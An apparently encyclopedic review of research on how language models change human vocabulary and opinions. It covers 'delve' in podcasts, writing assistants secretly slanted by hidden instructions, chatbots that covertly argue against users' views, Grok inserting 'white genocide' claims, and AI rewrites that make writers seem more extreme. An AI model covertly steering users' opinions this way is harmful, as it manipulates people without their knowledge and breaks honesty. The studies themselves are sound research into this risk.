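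The researchers began with 34 marker words from earlier research, 20 of which occurred in the transcripts. For each word, they took the natural logarithm of its later frequency divided by its earlier one, so that a doubling and a halving cancel out. They then averaged the results, giving less weight to very rare words. The average was 0.210, which means the marker words became about 23% more common (e^0.210 ≈ 1.23). As a baseline, they used 87 synonyms of marker words, whose average was 0.033, an increase of about 3% that is not significantly different from zero. These results show no sign that the marker words became more common by displacing their synonyms.

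Fourteen words became more frequent, five of them significantly ("surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant"). Six became less frequent, two of them significantly ("crucial" and "realm").

Anderson and colleagues found that "delve" rose by 47%, almost exactly the figure from the much larger study, but they could not rule out chance. The word went from about 31 uses to about 50 in the whole collection, or from one in every 341,000 words to one in every 233,000. The lack of statistical significance is weak evidence against a rise, because even 11 million words on either side of 2022 is a very small sample for a word that people say so rarely.

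The disagreement over "crucial" and "groundbreaking" is harder to explain. Both words credibly rose in the analysis by Yakura and colleagues, but in these 17 podcasts "crucial" fell by 25% and "groundbreaking" by 41%. The different methods could be responsible. If a word was already becoming rarer and its decline slowed after 2022, it would gain on its synthetic control while still falling in a plain before-and-after count. The choice of podcasts could also explain the difference. That marker words generally rose is better established than the change in any single word.

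### Rival explanations

Some speech in podcasts may still be scripted. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that some hosts read out advertisements or prepared questions, but argue that these make up a small part of each episode. The classifier in the larger study removes episodes that sound scripted, but it checks only the middle of a recording. It would therefore keep an episode in which the host reads an introduction written by ChatGPT ("today we delve into the science of sleep") and then chats freely for an hour. That episode would count as containing "delve", because the researchers record whether a word appears at all. Neither study tests how much of the rise comes from introductions, which could be done simply by leaving out the first few minutes of every episode.

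Trends that began before ChatGPT could explain some of the rise in the smaller study, which compares only two periods. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they have no counterfactual and that models may have amplified a change already under way.

Yakura and colleagues address this better. Their synthetic controls follow each word's earlier path, and they also checked the timing by pretending that ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, all early enough that the following 18 months ended before the real release. At those false dates, the top 36 words showed almost no average change of pace. The acceleration appeared only when the 18 months included the real launch, and it was strongest when the starting point was September 2023. The delay is plausible, since people would need time to hear a word often enough to adopt it.

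Changes of topic could also make certain words more common. Anderson and colleagues single out "align", because podcasters now often discuss how to align AI with human values. That word alone does not produce their result, since the simple average of the 20 log-ratios is 0.22 and stays at 0.22 without it. But "surpass", which rose most, could have risen partly because people were discussing machines surpassing humans, and nobody has checked the contexts in which speakers used it.

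A change of topic could also explain the rise of "innovative" and "groundbreaking" in the larger study, whose clearest results come from technology podcasts in the middle of an AI boom. When Yakura and colleagues ranked words only by how credibly their use had shifted, the ranking picked up changes of topic, with falls in "pandemic" and "vaccine" and rises in "gpu" and "python", two words ChatGPT does not particularly favour. The researchers argue that the marker words have no obvious connection with AI as a subject, which is convincing for "delve", "boast" and "meticulous" but less so for "innovative". They also used a language model to remove irrelevant meanings, so that a mention of Taylor Swift would not count as the adjective "swift".

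A few shows with a lot of speech could distort the results from a small collection. Anderson and colleagues balanced the number of episodes from each podcast, but not the number of words. *Lex Fridman* supplied 2.25 million words before 2022 and 3.61 million after, so its share of all the speech rose from 21% to 31%. If its guests have always used "surpass" unusually often, the word would become more common overall even if nobody had changed how they talk. The researchers do not address this problem, which could be solved by comparing each show only with itself. The larger study hardly has the problem, because it draws on more than 38,000 shows and the biggest supplies less than half a percent of the episodes. In its science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" rises by about half whether or not the ten shows that use it most are included.

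Testing many words is likely to turn up some that changed by chance. With 20 tests at the 5% level, we would expect about one false positive, and Anderson and colleagues found seven significant changes. They did not correct for the number of tests, and they advise caution about single words. Their tests also treat every use of a word as independent, although one guest may repeat the same word many times. That matters for a word like "boast", which rose from about nine uses to 23.

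Their average across all 20 words is less exposed to this problem. To address it directly in the larger study, Yakura and colleagues shuffled the GPT scores among the 3,535 words 1,000 times and recalculated the average for the top 36 each time. The real average was more than twice the upper end of the shuffled range, and it barely changed when they left out "delve".

### How strong the case is

The podcast counts do not track individual speakers. Half of the shows in the larger study supplied five episodes or fewer, so some of the rise could come from new hosts who talk differently rather than established hosts who changed. Anderson and colleagues note that proof would require tracking people over time and recording how much AI text they encounter, which nobody has done for speech.

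The picture-guessing experiment by Yakura and colleagues partly makes up for this, because it tested individuals. Players used the chatbot's word more often than the alternative, by 44 percentage points while the chatbot was in the game and by 36 points afterwards. When they later chose between the two words directly, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 players noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary, so most were not copying it on purpose.

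The conditions made people more likely to copy the chatbot's words, though. It used each word in several rounds of a short game, and the words were everyday ones like "mug". Switching from "cup" to "mug" for an afternoon is easier than starting to say "meticulous" and still saying it a year later.

The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then dropped. Its use in conference papers dropped similarly, which Kosch and colleagues attribute to newer models rather than to authors avoiding the word, because some other marker words did not decline. That explanation works less well for conversation, where no model supplies the words. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which replaced GPT-3.5 for free users in May 2024, also still inserted "delve" far more often than human authors did.

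Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" after the press and social media made it a sign of AI. This would explain why "delve" has fallen below its expected level in the sample of all categories, though that result is only just significant. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, have stayed above their expected levels. Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, investigates such avoidance as a separate way for language models to change a language.

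The evidence makes it likely that ChatGPT changed the vocabulary of some people who talk about science and technology in English. The timing fits, the words that became more common are the ones ChatGPT favoured, and the experiment supplies a mechanism. There is good evidence that the speakers had absorbed the words and were not reading some of them out, but it would be stronger if someone excluded the introductions. The evidence for the wider public is weak. The effect is also small, amounting to a few more uses of words that most people rarely say.

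The measurement may be difficult to repeat. For about 18 months, millions of people used a single model with an unusually recognisable vocabulary. GPT-5 no longer overuses most of those words, and people now use models from several companies, so any habits speakers pick up from today's models will be harder to detect.

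## Experiments with writing assistants that favour one side

People can start using the word "delve" because of a chatbot without changing their opinions. To test whether language models can also change opinions, researchers have asked people to write about a disputed question with a writing assistant that suggests text as they type, and have secretly set the assistant to favour one side.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) reported the first large experiment of this kind on a public issue. They tested for what they call latent persuasion, in which a tool changes people's opinions by making some views easier to write than others, without openly arguing for any of them. The idea builds on research showing that people often choose the most convenient option, such as a default, and a ready-made sentence works in the same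 way. A model can favour a view, and so influence its users, without anyone intending it.

### A hidden instruction

Jakesch and colleagues built a copy of a Reddit discussion page and asked 1,506 Americans to write a reply of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the rest had a writing assistant that used GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. Whenever a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, a suggested continuation began to appear in grey. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or keep typing.

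Half of these people used an assistant set up to argue that social media is good for society, and the other half used one set up to argue that it is bad. The researchers placed a hidden instruction before each draft, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad). The model still switched to the opposite view when a writer argued strongly for it, so they added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Raters judged that the intended side was supported by 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested, and by 62% of its endings to sentences the writer had begun.

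A separate group of 500 people labelled the opinion in each of the participants' 9,223 sentences. People without an assistant argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Compared with them, people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios, in which case the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, which is less than double. On a scale from −1 to 1, each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29 (Cohen's d = 0.5).

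Laziness explains some of this. The posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds moved by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. But four minutes is plenty of time to write five sentences, and most people did not just accept the assistant's suggestions. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

Opinions moved less than the posts did. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of the people who used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinions in the other direction by a similar amount (d = 0.19). Posts and opinions were measured on different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people wrote some things they did not go on to believe.

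Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who probably disagreed with the assistant, 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those who probably agreed with it. Only about 14% of participants guessed that the experiment might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task because they feared that people who had just stated a view would stick to it. Random assignment still lets them compare group averages, but it does not show whether the assistant changed opponents' minds or only swayed people who were undecided. At the end, the researchers asked participants what they had thought beforehand, but the assistant had shifted these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Any result that divides participants by their earlier opinion,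 including the one about who noticed the slant, therefore uses a slightly distorted measure.

### Live suggestions, lists and warnings

Three years later, several of the same researchers filled this gap with two experiments totalling 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026).

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about whether schools should use standardized tests. Some wrote alone, and some wrote with a version of GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests and suggested about 24 words at a time. Another group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without an assistant. The survey afterwards mixed the question about tests with questions on unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

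In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, a report for the news site PsyPost, Dolan (2026) writes that people who had used the assistant ended up with opinions nearly half a point closer to its side, on a five-point scale, than people who had written alone. Half a point is an effect size (d) of 0.5 if the standard deviation is one point, and 0.33 if it is 1.5 points. Either would be larger than the effect in 2023. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the live suggestions.

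About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This comparison is not randomized, since people chose whether to accept anything, but that choice probably made the shift look smaller. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none in 2026 probably included many opponents of standardized tests. If the suggestions had done nothing, this group should have been less favourable to the tests than the people who wrote alone.

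The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote anything. Each then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The opinions of people who used it moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not move. This shows that individuals changed their opinions, which the 2023 experiment could not show.

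In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested a continuation saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A participant who moved towards abolition after that may have learned a legal argument or started applying the word "cruel" to more things, and a rating from 1 to 5 cannot distinguish the two.

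The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it straight afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Warnings do help against chatbots that argue openly. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short notice explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present only one side. The notice cut the change in opinion by about 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no further difference.

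The contrast may come from the task. People who know that a chatbot is designed to persuade them can look for flaws in its arguments, while people writing an essay read each suggestion as a possible sentence of their own. The wording of the warnings may also matter. Science News compares one of the failed warnings to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which does not mention persuasion. An experiment that used the same warning for both kinds of tool would separate the two explanations.

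### What happens while people write

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how an assistant's suggestions end up in a text. They asked 19 people to write about social media with an assistant that favoured one side, then showed each person a replay of their session and asked what they had been thinking when each suggestion appeared.

Suggestions interrupted many of the writers while they were still working out what to say. One said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." They then asked themselves whether they agreed with the sentence, which is a much easier test to pass than whether they would have written it. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". After accepting a sentence, people often changed its wording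 or added an example from their own lives but kept its main idea.

The writers felt in control throughout because they could delete anything they disliked. But the assistant determined which ideas they could accept or reject. Bhat and colleagues compare this to how newspapers can influence which issues readers think about, even when they cannot control what readers conclude.

To see whether the pattern held for more people, Bhat and colleagues reanalysed 1,291 of the 1,506 sessions from the 2023 experiment. They used language models to sort the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text from people who used it. When people had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that they wrote about it were almost four times as high. The odds were still 65% higher when the researchers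 counted only the text that people had typed themselves.

Part of this association could arise because writers influence the suggestions. The assistant continues whatever the writer has begun, so someone who starts a sentence about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. Random assignment gives some protection against this, because prior interests cannot explain why people with the favourable assistant wrote about different topics from people with the critical one. It gives less protection for the 65% figure, and Bhat and colleagues accept that their work is not strictly causal.

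Writing times were consistent with the interviews. People who used the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone, presumably because they spent much of the saved time reading suggestions.

Writing about addiction instead of friendship is a change of framing, whether or not the writer's opinion of social media has moved.

### Why opinions move

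Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and the results provide some evidence for or against each.

The simplest explanation is that people learned something from the suggestions, which contained some arguments that were new to them. One interviewee said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant. The weaker effect of the list is the best evidence that new information is only part of the explanation. However, people can skim a list, whereas a suggestion appears at the cursor every time they pause, so some of the difference may come from how much they read.

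Jakesch and colleagues also argue against this explanation on the grounds that posts were slanted from the first sentence, whereas they would expect good arguments to change a writer's mind gradually. This argument is less convincing because it concerns the posts and not the writers' opinions. If the assistant supplied half of the first sentence, that sentence would be slanted even if the assistant had persuaded nobody.

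Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of having said something one does not believe, which people can relieve by changing the belief. Psychologists expect the effect to be strongest when people feel they acted freely, as the interviewees did. But the interviewees mostly accepted sentences they agreed with or at least did not object to, which would cause little discomfort. Dissonance also does not easily explain why people who accepted no suggestions changed their opinions, unless the suggestions had already changed what they wrote in their own words.

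According to self-perception theory, people partly work out what they think by observing what they say. A writer who notices that she has listed four harms of social media may conclude that she is against it. This should happen mainly to people without firm views, so the theory is a better explanation for opinion shifts on a topic like social media than on the death penalty. It is also consistent with writers not noticing the assistant's influence, since a writer who regards the text as her own has no reason to discount it as evidence of what she thinks.

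Jakesch and colleagues found that the opinions of people who accepted many suggestions shifted the most, as both cognitive dissonance theory and self-perception theory predict. However, people who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more suggestions, so the pattern could appear even if accepting them didn't change anyone's opinion.

The remaining explanation is that suggestions bring the arguments for one side to mind first when people give their opinions in the survey. Psychologists call this biased scanning. It accounts well for the people who accepted no suggestions, because someone who reads a sentence about addiction and rejects it has still thought about addiction. It also fits the finding that suggested topics appeared in text that people wrote themselves. But thinking about a topic does not always move people towards the assistant's side. Two of the interviewees took up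 suggested topics to argue against what the assistant had written.

Several of these processes probably operate together. Bhat and colleagues favour a combination they call self-persuasion: the assistant supplies an idea, the writer supports it with her own experience, and people find arguments they developed themselves especially convincing.

Researchers could help separate the explanations by showing people live suggestions that they cannot insert, which would reveal how much of the shift depends on using the text. They could also repeat the survey a month later, since the shift should fade quickly if the suggestions only made some arguments easier to recall.

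### Chatbots told to persuade

The body of research on chatbots that argue openly is much larger, and it has begun to show how long such changes in opinion last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model did. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

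Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is about an eighth of the range, so the slanted writing assistants moved people roughly as far as GPT-4o did by arguing with them. The comparison is rough because the topics and participants differed, but the similarity is still surprising. In the chatbot experiments, the most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, and models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, even though the settings that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate. An assistant that offers a sentence at a time cannot supply nearly as many facts, so its influence probably depends more on the act of writing.

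*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Models were more persuasive than elite debaters, four of them world champions, even after the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them. The advantage disappeared when the researchers restricted a model to messages of human length at human speed, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Five to ten months later, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

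Some of the change in opinion from one conversation can therefore last for months, but most of it disappears. Nobody has followed up people who used a slanted writing assistant, so they may have gone back to their earlier opinions within a week.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the topic and paid people to spend time on it. Outside experiments, people mostly use AI for other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closest to testing everyday use, but it used a chatbot rather than a writing assistant.

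The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week, on any topic, for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used the normal chatbot and, at the end, had one conversation in which it openly argued against their view.

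Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open argument moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. Treated as votes on a $1,500 monthly payment, the covert effect was 1 percentage point and the open effect was 21 percentage points.

The covert effect was small partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw an argument about basic income, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

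Rarity is only part of the explanation. After adjusting for who had received the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more. A brief remark in a conversation about something else seems to have little effect. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 words in the open argument.

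Another test in the same project falls between these extremes. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly either favourable or balanced. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, close to the effect of the favourable writing assistant in 2023, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. This result is the best available hint of how long covert influence lasts after a single task. It also comes from a different research team, which matters because the three studies of slanted writing assistants all share several authors.

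The table compares the size and duration of these effects. The figures for Velez and colleagues are in standard deviations, like d.

| Study | What participants did | Immediate change | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote one post with a slanted assistant | 0.19 to 0.22 (d) | No follow-up |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Wrote one essay with a slanted assistant | Nearly 0.5 points on a five-point scale | No follow-up |
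| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Had one conversation with a persuasive chatbot | About 10 points out of 100 | 36% to 42% of the effect left after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Had one conversation with a persuasive chatbot | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Velez and colleagues | Discussed social media with a covertly slanted chatbot | 0.17 | 0.10 after three weeks |
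| Velez and colleagues | Used a covertly slanted chatbot for eight weeks | 0.03 | No follow-up |
| Velez and colleagues | Had one open argument with a chatbot | 0.36 | No follow-up |

### Slanted assistants outside the laboratory

No study appears to have measured opinion change among people who use a slanted writing assistant for their own emails, posts and documents. The results for chatbots may not apply, because a chatbot risks sounding odd if it argues about a subject such as basic income before the user brings it up. People using a writing assistant have already chosen their subject, and the assistant can suggest a slanted sentence whenever they pause.

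On the other hand, people may not often write about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 5.8% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If emails are similar, a slanted assistant would seldom have political text to complete.

The experiments also used an extreme slant. Jakesch and colleagues chose it to find out how much influence was possible. Separate experiments test assistants that nobody has slanted. Still, a heavy slant in a popular product is plausible. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

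That episode was easy to spot, and even a discreet slant may drive users away from a company's product. In the eight-week experiment, people with the covertly slanted chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to go on using it. Participants in the writing experiments, by contrast, spent a few minutes on one task and could not switch to another tool.

The topic probably matters too. Jakesch and colleagues picked social media because few people have entrenched views on it, and Velez and colleagues picked basic income for a similar reason. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports that slanted answers from an AI search tool strongly affected opinions of ranked-choice voting, a little-known electoral system, but had less effect on people who had already come across it. Still, opinions on the death penalty and similarly familiar issues also shifted,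 at least for the length of a survey.

Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election. Velez and colleagues agree that a small effect could matter in a close race. But their estimate of 1 percentage point has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it is compatible with no change in votes.

The slanted posts could also influence the people who read them. In 2023, the assistants changed what people wrote more than what they believed. A post slanted by an assistant looks to readers like a stranger's sincere opinion and carries no warning about AI. None of these experiments measured whether such posts change readers' minds.

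## Experiments on what ordinary AI help does to stance and framing

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with a letter or an essay use a product that nobody has secretly set to favour one side. Two research projects from 2026 tested how this ordinary help affects the positions people express in writing. Their results seem to conflict, since AI made writers seem more extreme in one project, while AI use was associated with more neutral essays in the other.

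### Political paragraphs judged by strangers

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on three political proposals each, drawn from a list of 100 that included making Covid-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. The participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

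ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, chosen at random, then wrote another paragraph for each writer. The model was given the writer's rating, reasons or finished paragraph, also chosen at random. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion. Finally, they chose which version they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

Participants chose the AI's version in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Convenience cannot explain this, because they had already written their own paragraph. In just over half of cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better. They edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and mostly changed very little. Agreeing with a finished text is easier than producing one, as Bhat and colleagues found with slanted suggestions.

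Next, 10,017 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them, and rated each on 29 measures. The researchers compared each AI paragraph, including any edits, with the same writer's own paragraph on the same proposal, so differences between people who like using AI and people who don't cannot explain the results. The main analysis left out cases where writers preferred their own version, since they would probably not have sent the AI version. Including these cases did not change the conclusions.

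When writers used AI, readers rated them 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry. Readers rated the paragraphs 23.4 points more informative, which was the largest change. They also thought the writers were richer and better educated. The odds that they placed a writer in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high.

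A shift of 4.5 points in one paragraph is small, but such shifts could add up if millions of people use the same few models. On average, the three models changed readers' impressions by almost exactly the same amount, and never significantly in opposite directions.

Readers' ratings of the AI paragraphs also varied less on 22 of the 29 measures. AI made the writers who had seemed least confident seem 18.3 points more confident, but raised the ratings of those who had already seemed confident by only 2.6 points. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since some very low scores may have come from unusually harsh readers.

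Röttger and colleagues tested whether the AI simply expressed what people thought better than they could themselves. They compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident the writer was. Readers' impressions were less accurate when they read the AI's version.

The change was smaller when the writer had done more of the work, and drafting the text first roughly halved it. Averaged over the 20 measures with a 100-point scale, readers' impressions moved by 10.5 points when the model received only a rating and by 10.2 when it received a list of reasons. They moved by 6.0 points when the model was asked to "improve" a finished paragraph and by 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" one.

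### Warnings, instructions and a trained filter

Writers did not want their political views to seem more extreme, but they approved paragraphs that had this effect while also making their writing clearer. When Röttger and colleagues asked how acceptable each kind of change would be, the average rating was 81 out of 100 for clearer writing and 35 for political views that seemed more extreme.

The writers may not have known that AI has this effect, so the researchers recruited another 669 and showed some of them a pop-up warning, once before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose a version. Some warnings mentioned that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. None reliably changed how often people edited or preferred the AI's text.

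The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But a writer cannot learn from a general warning whether her paragraph overstates her view, or by how much. Writers might edit more if they could see how readers had rated both versions.

The researchers also tried to change the AI's output in a test with 769 new writers. They used only lists of reasons as input, because the effect on extremity was largest with that kind of input. Without any intervention, AI made these writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. With a 113-word instruction that told the model about the problem and asked it to preserve the writer's stance, the increase was 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

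A trained filter worked better, cutting the effect to 3.4 points. The researchers used the readers' ratings from the main experiment to train two reward models. One predicted the stance readers would see in an AI paragraph, and the other used a writer's list of reasons to predict the stance they would have seen in a paragraph she wrote herself. The system generated several paragraphs and kept the one whose predicted stance was closest to hers, penalizing overstatement more heavily than understatement.

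However, writers liked the filtered paragraphs less. They preferred the AI's version to their own 48.8% of the time with the filter and 58.9% without it. The filter also removed some of the confidence and clarity that writers valued, because readers tend to see confident writers as more extreme (the correlation was 0.60). A company that made its assistant more faithful in this way might lose users. Röttger and colleagues suspect that preference training causes the problem, since human raters may favour answers that sound confident and well informed.

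### Effects on readers

Röttger and colleagues also tested whether the AI paragraphs change readers' minds. They asked 7,996 people for their opinions before and after reading paragraphs from the main experiment. On a 100-point scale, the AI paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further towards the writer's side than the human ones did.

Another 802 readers played a game that measures trust. Each received 20 pence and could give any part of it to the author of a paragraph. The author would receive three times what the reader gave and could return some of it. Readers gave 1.56 pence more to authors whose paragraph came from AI.

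Both effects were largest where AI had most changed readers' impressions of the writer. There, the AI paragraphs had an advantage of 2.87 points in persuasion and 2.49 pence in trust. Where AI had changed impressions least, they had no detectable advantage in persuasion and an advantage of only 0.58 pence in trust.

This does not prove that distorted impressions make readers more trusting or easier to persuade. AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, and almost any competent rewrite of a weak paragraph would be more persuasive. Readers may have responded to fuller explanations rather than to how extreme or confident the writer seemed.

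### Essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave people much more freedom. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with the chatbot GPT-4o mini, used however they liked. Of the 55, 28 used it lightly, for example to look for arguments or get feedback, and said it had produced less than 40% of their text. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

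The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, label each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This increase is relative, so if 40% of the essays written alone had been neutral, about 68% of heavy users' essays would have been. Compared with people who wrote alone, heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were equally satisfied with them.

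The headline figure leaves out people who had the chatbot but used it only lightly, so the comparison is no longer randomized. The researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view about money has more reason to let a chatbot write the essay, and would probably have written a more neutral one anyway. A fair test would compare all 55 people who had the chatbot with all 45 who did not.

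Some of the neutrality also came from the users' own instructions. Abdulhai and colleagues reproduce one heavy user's essay as an example of a neutral, balanced answer. The transcript shows that the user had told the chatbot to argue that people need some money to meet basic needs, but that money alone cannot make them truly happy.

### Edits to finished drafts

The second part of the project avoids self-selection. It uses 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Experts had commented on each draft, and the students had revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the essay.

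They compared the revisions using text embeddings, which represent each text as a point in space so that texts with similar content lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions generally moved the essays further, and all in much the same direction.

In one draft, a student wrote that gradually introducing the cars would cause lingering tension, and that perhaps America was not ready because the advantages did not outweigh the disadvantages. Claude Haiku was asked to revise the grammar. It wrote instead that the tension would last only until production costs fell, and it reversed the student's comparison by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It still concluded that America was not ready, but it dropped the "perhaps" and added that this was only until the cars could be introduced efficiently.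 The new passage is more favourable to the cars and more certain, and it contradicts itself.

That example shows that a grammar edit can change a claim, but this probably happens less in ordinary use than in the experiment. The models also received the experts' comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they may have changed some of the content to follow those comments. Without the comments, grammar edits moved the essays about a third as far. On one measure, the distance for GPT-5 mini fell from 0.042 to 0.013.

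The experiment's "minimal" edits were not very minimal. The prompt told the models to rewrite the essay and keep it to a similar length, so a model that rewrote the essay was following its instructions.

### Reviews of scientific papers

Abdulhai and colleagues studied the effects of professionals' AI use by examining peer reviews for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. Each review includes a score for the paper. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified 21% of the 2026 reviews as AI-generated. The team selected about 9,000 papers that had received one AI-generated review and one written entirely by a person, then used GPT-4o to identify up to three strengths and three weaknesses in each review.

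The two kinds of review stressed different things:

| What the review mentioned | Human reviews | AI-generated reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Lack of clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Results may not generalize, as a weakness | 11% | 18% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |

If such reviews became the norm, authors would have less reason to write clearly and more reason to test their methods in many settings.

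The AI-generated reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10 in steps of two. The paper's abstract describes this 0.3-point gap as a full point. A small gap fits an earlier estimate, cited in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 gave the higher score in 53.4% of pairs.

These differences are correlations. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers as the cause, but not differences between reviewers. An overworked reviewer, or one who knows little about the topic, may be both more lenient and more likely to use AI. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it, protected the paper's confidentiality and took responsibility for the result. Abdulhai and colleagues incorrectly write that the conference forbade AI-generated reviews, which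 would have made reviewers careful to hide them.

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), three models reviewed ICLR 2026 papers and chose their own scores, which averaged between 6.8 and 7.9, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. The AI-generated reviews that people submitted gave much lower scores than the three models did, so many reviewers probably chose the score themselves and had a model write the reasons.

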